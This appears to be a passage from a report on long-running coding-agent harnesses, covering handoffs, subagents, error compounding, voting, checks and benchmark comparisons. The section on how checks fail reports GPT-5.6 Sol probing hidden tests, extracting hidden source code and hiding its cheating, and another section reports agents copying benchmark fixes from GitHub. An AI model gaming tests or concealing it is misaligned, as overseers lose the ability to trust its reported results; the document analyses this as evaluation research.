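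Giving the next session the whole conversation instead of notes may help very little. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects, each with at least three bugs. The agent fixed the bugs in order, working on code that it had already changed. Seven models fixed an average of 36.5% of the bugs with a fresh conversation for each one, and 36.9% with the earlier conversation carried over. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier fixes with the correct ones, the average rose to 58.9%. Most of the loss therefore came from the state of the code, which carrying over the conversation does not repair.

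GPT-5.5 was an exception. It improved from 42.2% to 46.8% with the old conversation, so some models may be able to use a long history. The fresh sessions had no handoff notes, so the experiment didn't measure how much good notes would have helped.

### Subagents that return only a summary

A harness can also keep text out of the main session from the start. The main agent gives a question to a subagent, which has its own context window, and receives only the answer. Anthropic says that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens while exploring and return 1,000 to 2,000. In Thoughtworks' login example, a subagent would search and report that `session-manager.ts` already implements the protected cookies, and name the function to reuse. The guide and the test log would never enter the main window, so the cookie rule would have much less text around it.

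The saving can be large because the main session would otherwise resend the exploration at every later step. If the exploration takes 30,000 tokens and 50 steps remain, the model would read another 1.5 million tokens with the exploration in the main window, but only 75,000 with a 1,500-token answer in its place.

The main agent doesn't see the evidence behind the subagent's answer. If the subagent overlooked a second place where the program stores tokens, the summary won't show the omission, and checking would mean repeating the search. Delegating edits may be riskier than delegating searches. Jin and colleagues also compared three ways of managing context when agents had to build on their own earlier fixes. Compared with working from correct code, accuracy fell by 33% when the agent kept its full history, by 40% with summaries, and by 41% when subagents viewed and edited the files. However,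 the editing subagents usually ran on smaller models, which may explain some of the drop, and the result is weak evidence about subagents that only search.

### Documentation that an agent can navigate

Handoff notes cover recent work, but a large codebase also needs lasting documentation. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI keeps this documentation in the repository so that agents can read it. If the engineers agree on a design in Slack, the agents can't follow it until someone records it in a file.

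The team first put its guidance in one large AGENTS.md, an instruction file that Codex loads at the start of a session. Lopopolo gives four reasons why this failed. The file took up space in the context window that the task and the code needed. It presented so many rules as important that agents couldn't tell which ones mattered for the task. People stopped maintaining it, so it filled up with outdated rules. And a single block of text was hard to check automatically.

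The new AGENTS.md has about 100 lines and mostly tells the agent where to look. It leads to a separate description of the architecture and to a documentation folder that includes:

- design documents, with an index and a note of whether each one has been verified;
- plans for complex work, both active and completed, with logs of progress and decisions;
- product specifications and a description of the database;
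- a list of known technical debt, meaning shortcuts that the team will need to fix later;
- a grade for the quality of each part of the product.

An agent working on the payments page can start with the entry file, open the relevant design document and leave the rest unread. If it resumes an unfinished plan, it can read the decision log for earlier choices and the reasons for them. Thoughtworks describes the same approach applied to a 6,000-line guide to a company's procedures. Once the guide was split into an index and smaller files, an agent could answer a question about one approval policy by reading a few hundred lines across five files.

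The entry file should be short because the agent rereads it at every step, as part of the preamble *P* in the token formula. If a line averages ten tokens, a 100-line file adds 100,000 tokens to a run of 100 steps, and a 6,000-line file adds 6 million. A document that the agent opens halfway through a run adds tokens only from that point on.

Separate files also need more upkeep, because there are more links to break and more places where old information can remain. The team runs automated checks that the documents are up to date, link to each other and have the right structure. A "doc-gardening" agent also regularly looks for passages that no longer match how the code behaves and opens pull requests to correct them. An ordinary program can find a broken link, but judging whether a paragraph still describes the code correctly depends on the agent.

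Outdated documents can lead an agent to introduce errors. In another of Thoughtworks' examples, an index still lists a web address that the developers have retired, so an agent mistakenly restores it in the code. Thoughtworks advises trusting the code when it conflicts with a document, except perhaps in a new project, where the document may describe something nobody has built yet. Lopopolo doesn't compare agents with and without the new layout, so the evidence for the layout is mainly one team's experience.

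### StateHarness

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, offer a more direct test of whether structured notes help. They added a note-keeping system to Claude Code and compared it with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both. The agent maintains four records:

- **Task state:** what it is working on and its current hypothesis, in one line of at most 200 characters.
- **Event log:** edits, test results, decisions and ideas it has ruled out, with the reasons.
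- **Relation notes:** other code, tests and documents that a change might affect.
- **Procedure guidance:** methods that have failed repeatedly and that it should check or avoid.

StateHarness uses fixed rules to copy the current task, recent events and relevant warnings into a short working brief, so no model has to summarise the history. After every few edits or test runs, it reminds the agent to update the records. When the agent changes how other code must call a function, or deletes a source file, StateHarness searches the repository for places the change could affect. If the agent seems stuck, for example because it keeps rereading the same file, a separate session can study the full log and point out something the agent has overlooked.

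The researchers used three benchmarks. In RefactorBench, the agent must make a series of changes to the structure of a codebase, and further checks test whether it also updated related files. The researchers ran five of the long command-line tasks in Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench. They also used 37 chains from ChainSWE, but gave the agent all the bugs in a chain at once, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Jin and colleagues. On the last two benchmarks, they also tested LongHorizon-Harness, a heavier system in which a manager assigns work to fresh sessions and an auditor reviews it.

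| Measure | Claude Code | LongHorizon-Harness | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: whole chains completed | 29.4% | not tested | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: related files updated correctly | 87.0% | not tested | 95.4% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench: mean reward | 0.427 | 0.525 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: regressions (passing tests that broke) | 16 | 47 | 23 |

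The clearest improvement is in updating related files, which the relation notes are meant to help with. Scores on checks of the requested changes themselves rose only from 94.6% to 95.9%. The gain in completed chains, from 29.4% to 35.3%, may be a single chain, since those percentages match five and six chains out of 17. The ChainSWE percentages similarly match 40 and 45 fixed bugs out of 114.

With StateHarness, the agent fixed more bugs but also broke more tests that had passed before, with regressions rising from 16 to 23. These small totals are hard to interpret because a single bad edit can break many tests. In one chain, ordinary Claude Code fixed a bug but broke ten other tests, and it stopped after running only the tests for that bug. With StateHarness, the agent also began with a change that was too broad, but it ran the related tests, found a failure and narrowed the fix. It didn't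 do this reliably, since regressions rose overall.

On ChainSWE, the system also used 42% more recorded tokens and took 28% longer to run, and the token count doesn't fully include the diagnostic sessions. Since the researchers tested the whole system together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the notes rather than the repository search or the instructions to run more tests. Each ChainSWE run was one continuous session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the notes would help a fresh session take over.

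An agent can keep accurate notes and still fail to act on them. In one command-line task, an agent had to write a program that compressed data to within set targets. It measured the result, recorded that it had missed the targets, noted that more adjustment might be needed, and stopped.

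## Why do errors build up over a long run, and how far can checking repair them?

An agent that does nine tasks in ten correctly is useful for single jobs, but it will seldom finish a long project without a mistake. If a project has twenty such tasks and all must be right, the chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even at 99% per task, it is about 82%.

A check improves these odds because the harness can discard a bad result and try again. Suppose the check is perfect and the agent gets up to three attempts at each task. A task then fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens one time in a thousand, and the whole project succeeds about 98% of the time. The retries add little work, since the agent makes only 1.11 attempts per task on average.

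Real checks let some wrong work through. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. In all other cases the check rejects it and the agent tries again. If the harness continues until the check accepts something, the accepted work is right with probability

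*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 90% and *f* at 20%, the chance that an accepted task is right is 97.8%, and the chance that all twenty are right is 64%. More attempts can't raise these figures, because the harness never retries faulty work it has accepted.

| Check | Attempts allowed | Each task right | Whole project right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% | 12% |
| Perfect | 3 | 99.9% | 98% |
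| Accepts 20% of wrong work | Unlimited | 97.8% | 64% |
| Accepts 5% of wrong work | Unlimited | 99.4% | 90% |

The quality of the check matters even more when the tasks are hard. If the agent gets only half of its attempts right, it still completes the project when it has a perfect check and unlimited retries. With a check that accepts 20% of wrong work, each accepted task has an 83% chance of being right, and the whole project has less than a 3% chance.

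These figures assume that every task has to be right, that nobody repairs a fault later, and that the check never rejects correct work. They also assume that attempts are independent, so a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Suppose instead that the agent always gets eighteen of the twenty tasks right and always fails the other two. Its success rate is still 90%, but no number of retries will finish the project. A perfect check would at least show which two tasks need a person's attention. The check that accepts a fifth of wrong work would pass a faulty version of each after five attempts on average, and the harness would report the project as finished.

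### A half-life for agents

Some evidence on which of these pictures is closer to the truth comes from METR's measurements of how success falls with the length of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

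*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h*, the 50% time horizon, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. We would expect this curve if a task were a long series of small steps, each equally likely to ruin the attempt, and the agent never recovered from a mistake.

On this model, splitting up a task does not by itself make success more likely. The chance of completing six ten-minute pieces in a row is the same as the chance of completing one hour-long piece, so all of the benefit comes from checking each piece before starting the next.

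The constant-failure-rate model also predicts a shorter horizon at higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. AIgazine reported that its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon is therefore about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 either failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate implies or completed more long ones.

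Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task, and found that it falls. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If this were true, an agent would be most likely to fail early in a task, and replacing it with a fresh session halfway through would bring back that early risk.

However, the same curve can appear when some tasks are harder than others of the same length, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 24 minutes on the harder third of tasks and 12 hours on the rest. On tasks of 27 minutes, it completes 46% of the harder ones and 97% of the others, or 80% overall. On tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, it completes almost none of the harder ones and 76% of the others, or 50% overall. This invented mixture reproduces Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% horizons, even though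 the failure rate stays constant within each task.

Retries help less in the mixture. If the agent completes half of the tasks of a certain length and its attempts are independent, three attempts with a perfect check will complete 88% of them. In the mixture, three attempts complete only 66% of the tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, because retries complete almost none of the awkward ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kind METR fits can show that the failure rate declines within tasks. If a curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, failure rates that stay constant within each task but differ between tasks can produce it, and so can rates that rise as a task goes on.

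Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is constant on each task, two runs both succeed as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long, because squaring the success probability 2^(−*t*/*h*) has the same effect as doubling *t*. Zhao tested this on METR's data. For the typical frontier model, two runs both succeeded about as often as a single run did on tasks only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, so the outcomes of repeated runs matched more often than a constant rate predicts.

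Zhao gives two possible explanations. Failure may become more likely as a task goes on, for instance because errors compound, or a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they never include the same task at more than one length. The result is also weaker in METR's newer data. When Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people directly, the results were inconclusive for all ten frontier models.

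Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Whatever the cause of this agreement, an agent that has failed once is unlikely to succeed under identical conditions. A retry is more likely to succeed if the harness changes something, for example by passing on the error message, cutting the task into smaller pieces or using a different model.

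Task length may also be a measure of difficulty rather than a count of chances to fail. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares it to a chess rating, where a player's chance of winning depends on the gap between two ratings. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), so it completes half of the tasks of length *h*. If we cut one of those tasks into ten equal pieces, treat each as a separate task and check none of them, the chance that all ten are right is 39%. Dividing work without checking it would therefore do harm under this model, but make no difference under the half-life model. Both models fit METR's curve about equally well.

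More recent models have much longer horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours at least, and warns that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The figures cover mostly software tasks that a program can score. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

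### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the error rate changes during a run. To avoid the need for planning or outside knowledge, they gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

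Almost every model got the first addition right, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on, which a constant failure rate can't explain.

To test whether the growing context caused this decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. As they put more wrong answers into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for bigger models. They call this effect self-conditioning and attribute it to training, in which a model learns to continue text in a likely way. When the record is full of mistakes, the likely continuation is another mistake.

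Deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect, which is a further reason to reset the context after a session has gone badly. Telling the model to verify its own answers removed only part of it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their training may not be the only explanation, because the harness also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped.

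Most current coding agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may affect them less than it affected the models in the main experiment. But Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents on three more realistic benchmarks, covering household tasks, research questions and online shopping. A coding agent's mistakes also remain in the files, a problem that the addition task leaves out. A fresh session starts with a clean conversation but inherits the faulty code, and faulty code was the main cause of failure in the chains of bugs that Jin and colleagues studied.

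Small improvements in accuracy can still make runs much longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, an agent has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps in a row. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In the same study, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432.

### Voting on very small steps

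A harness can make each step more accurate without a better model by asking the same model several times and comparing its answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

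The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call. For every move, the harness kept asking until one answer led every other by *k* votes.

The probability that the right answer wins has a short derivation. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, and let each vote be right with probability *p*. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number *w* of wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

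*p*^(*w*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*w*

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

*p*^*w* (1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*)

The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. That ratio doesn't depend on *w*, and every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the totals. The right answer therefore wins with probability

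*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 99.9% and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is then 99.9%, and each move takes about three calls. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the required lead, *k*, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system solved the puzzle without an error.

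Here too, voting works less well when errors are not independent. The researchers noticed that replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. They discarded replies of more than 750 tokens and any in the wrong format. This helped mainly because such replies tended to be wrong on the same moves. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that a model is less likely to repeat the same error.

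Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its accuracy to 23%.

Voting works on the puzzle because of several features that an open project lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the models didn't have to choose one by vote. Each move had one right answer under that strategy, and the harness could compare answers by exact match. The position of the disks also contained all the information the next call needed. In a software project, two correct versions of a function seldom match word for word, and the right choice may depend on what a customer meant or on a feature that nobody has built yet. If the plan is wrong, all the answers that follow it will be wrong in the same way.

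Open projects are also hard to cut into pieces this small. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of decisions in each piece, because complete answers rarely match. At 99% accuracy per decision, voting on blocks of 1,000 decisions would cost on the order of 20,000 times as much as voting on each decision separately. This helps explain why Sinha and colleagues gained very little from majority votes on long additions, where each vote came only after many steps.

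The method is better suited to repetitive work with short, comparable answers, such as reading the due date on each of a million invoices. As the researchers acknowledge, an ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi in a few lines of code. Their result shows that a process built from unreliable model calls can be reliable when somebody already knows the procedure.

### How checks fail

Most projects have to rely on checks that judge a finished piece of work, and one easy option is to have the agent judge its own. Anthropic found this unreliable when it developed its harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good.

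A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real fault, then dismiss it as minor and approve the work. It tended to test only the obvious uses of a program, so it missed subtle bugs. The developer read its logs, looked for decisions that a person would have made differently, and changed its instructions to address them. This tuning was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Even after tuning, the evaluator overlooked small layout problems and bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

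For design work, the developer also gave the evaluator sample reviews with detailed scores, so that its judgments would match the developer's. The generator received the same grading criteria, and their wording influenced the designs. A line describing the best designs as "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a particular look. Scores generally rose from round to round, but the developer regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the final one. When a score has guided the work, a rise in that score is therefore weak evidence that the product is better.

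The formula at the start of this section can't be applied to Anthropic's evaluator, because Anthropic didn't report what share of faulty work the evaluator still accepted. A firm could estimate that share by planting known faults in finished work and counting how many the evaluator misses. The estimate would hold only for faults similar to the planted ones.

Some faults escape because the check tests the wrong thing. In Anthropic's music program, the record button switched on and off, but the program never captured sound from the microphone. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. A test that clicks the record button and checks for a change of color would pass. To find the fault, the test has to record something and check for the sound, so whoever writes it has to think about what the feature is for. Anthropic's evaluator did catch these unfinished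 features, which programmers call stubs, by comparing the running program with the specification.

An agent can also try to get around the check. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes two of the methods. The model sometimes made intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model also tried to hide its cheating.

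The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to interpret. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure reliable. The lower one could be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high, because METR could exclude only the cheating it detected. OpenAI required review and approval of METR's post before publication.

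Gaming of this kind makes the retry formula unreliable. The formula assumes that *f* is a fixed property of the check and that wrong work arrives at random. An agent that has found a loophole submits wrong work that is sure to pass, which moves *f* towards 100%. At 100%, accepted work is right no more often than unchecked work. Extra attempts may even do harm, because the agent learns more about how the check works from each rejection. Hiding the tests helps only if the agent can't reach them, and Sol reached some of them.

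### Code that passes its tests and becomes harder to change

Even a sound test suite usually checks only a program's current behavior. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents keep extending their own code. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files it produced at the previous one, but none of the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

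In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints require the tool to handle JavaScript and C++, then to search for patterns in the structure of the code, then to make automatic fixes, and finally to handle three more languages. An agent that spread Python-specific rules throughout its first version has to rewrite much of the program, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can add to the existing code.

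None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a strict standard because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Counting only the tests for new features, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. The core tests cover what the specification states or shows directly. Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed them fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

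Orlanski and colleagues also measured the condition of the code. One measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded. The other, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. They give each function a weight,

*weight* = *C* × √*L*

where *C* counts the independent paths through the function and *L* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with *C* above 10. For example, a program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines, which weigh 12 each. Its erosion is 200/320, or about 63%.

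Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Agents tended to add each new feature to an existing function instead of reorganizing the program. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, as the agent wrote almost identical code for each of seven options.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose over time in 53% of the GitHub projects. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times faster per step in the agents' code. The growth comparison is rough because they sampled up to 30 saved changes from each project's history, and the work between two samples may not match the work in a checkpoint.

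Instructions improved the code at the start more than they slowed its later decline. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next, and only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with. A harness could also schedule separate cleaning tasks or reject any change that makes a function too complex, but the researchers tested only different prompts, so the benchmark doesn't show how well either would work.

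It is harder to establish that the eroded code caused the later failures. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times from the start to the end of a problem, as we would expect if the code had become harder to change. But the programs had also grown, and the later requests may have been more difficult. Orlanski and colleagues mention a similar decline in another benchmark, EvoClaw, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own code over 98 milestones. A direct test would give some agents the eroded program and others a tidy program that behaves identically, then ask both groups to add the same feature.

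If erosion makes later tasks harder, even a modest effect would matter over a long project. Suppose the agent's chance of getting a task right falls by one percentage point with each task, from 90% on the first to 71% on the twentieth. With the check that accepts a fifth of wrong work, the chance that the whole project is right would be about 38%, compared with 64% if the agent's chance stayed at 90% throughout.

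## Does changing the harness change what a fixed model can do?

A harness that checks each task and retries those that fail can, in principle, make a fixed model far more useful on a long project. But firms usually choose between finished products such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and they need to know whether that choice affects the results.

"More capable" could mean that the model succeeds more often at the same task, that it can carry out longer work, or that each success costs less. One can change without the others. For example, a harness that halves the tokens per task without changing the pass rate makes the model cheaper to use but no better at programming. The evidence on success and cost is fairly good for tasks that fit into one session, and much weaker for longer work.

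### Swapping the harness and running it again

An agent doesn't get the same result every time. If a model solves 24 of 45 problems in one harness and 21 in another, the gap could come from the harness or from chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the effect of chance by rerunning the same model on the same tasks in the same harness.

The study tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports and change requests from Python projects. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, special tools for reading and editing files, and automatic compaction. The third harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, and an attempt ends if the history outgrows the context window. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which the benchmark's annotators estimated would each take a person more than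 an hour. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks.

The agents could reach the model but not the internet. SWE-bench takes its bugs from public projects, so the real fixes are on GitHub, and in Liu and Han's early runs, which still had internet access, many agents downloaded them. The DeepSeek and Qwen models did so in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while the Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that downloaded the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. A harness with a better search tool could therefore have seemed better at programming. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the connection itself instead of relying on instructions alone.

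*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a newer benchmark. One frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of those tasks when it couldn't access GitHub. However, testing offline also excludes any advantage a harness might gain from legitimate web searches, such as reading a library's documentation.

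The table shows the number of hard tasks each model passed in each harness. If a cell has several numbers, each comes from a separate run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
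| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness had the highest score on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, a harness swap also changed 13%, and a model swap changed 26%. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the pass rates moved less than the individual outcomes.

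If a harness made particular tasks solvable, it should solve them again when the run is repeated. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, one harness solved a task and another failed it in both runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and the result reversed in the other 7. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that any harness consistently solves particular tasks that another fails.

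### How luck can look like a harness effect

A simple calculation shows how large a gap chance can produce. Suppose two runs of *n* tasks disagree on a share *d* of them, and only luck decides which run passes each of those tasks. The difference in passes then behaves like heads minus tails in *dn* coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of √(*dn*). As a share of all the tasks, that is

√(*d*/*n*)

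When *d* is 13%, the standard deviation is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. A gap between two single runs has to be about twice the standard deviation before luck is an unlikely explanation. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

Even on the larger set, a single run can suggest a harness effect that another run doesn't show. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference.

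Across the 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over the four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends about twenty times as much fixed text with every step. In 8 of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses on a single model, the data rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

Liu and Han also tested the harnesses on two other kinds of work, using only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, the harnesses passed between 87.0% and 88.8%. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

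These benchmarks may understate what a harness can do. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the larger set, which leaves little room for improvement. Dan and colleagues point out that the fixes in SWE-bench Verified are old enough that models may have seen them in training, and a model that remembers the answer needs less help from its harness. All the tasks are also short, so the handoff problems of long projects rarely arise.

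### When the pairing matters

Some harnesses did make a real difference to particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is how the harnesses handle the limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached that limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, which happened in 52 attempts. OpenCode ended the attempt instead, which happened 34 times, and all but one of those attempts failed.

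To test this explanation, Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks. It then passed 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. The increase supports the explanation but fell just short of statistical significance. If they are right, the largest well-measured harness effect in the study came from a small fault a developer could fix in an afternoon.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a gap of 14 percentage points. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the gap appeared in both runs. On the 445 easier tasks, however, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A firm might have bought OpenCode after testing it with this model but would have rejected it after testing it with the other.

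Smaller studies found similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Each pairing ran only once, so by the formula above, luck could produce a gap of about 8 points. imec, a Belgian research institute, tested three harnesses with two models, and every combination solved between 44% and 53% of the coding tasks.

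Dan and colleagues used a much larger set of 642 tasks and ran three models in the harnesses mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which did worst in Pi. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%, and most of the rest was variation between runs. The model and harness shares are small partly because the benchmark has become easy, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

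Researchers can also test the value of harness engineering by following one harness as its developers update it. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code with the same model on 50 SWE-bench tasks, twice each. The average pass rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend over time. The best release, one of the earliest, scored 39%, and the worst scored 23%.

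Much of that 16-point range is probably luck. Two runs of a release disagreed on about 12% of tasks. At that rate, the scores of 35 identical releases tested this way would still span about 10 points between the luckiest and the unluckiest. The researchers also stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which could have hidden any benefit from features that help an agent work for longer.

*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun and colleagues (2026), compares the effect of harnesses with that of models. According to Liu and Han, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Most of these scores came from single runs, so the 4.9-point range may be partly luck. The 16.8-point range depends on the choice of models, because adding one weak model would widen it.

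### Why some studies find gaps above 20 points

Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to contradict this. On Claw-SWE-bench, by Zheng and colleagues, scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses running the same model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) compares this with the benchmark's 29.4-point range across models, which would make the harness almost as important as the model.

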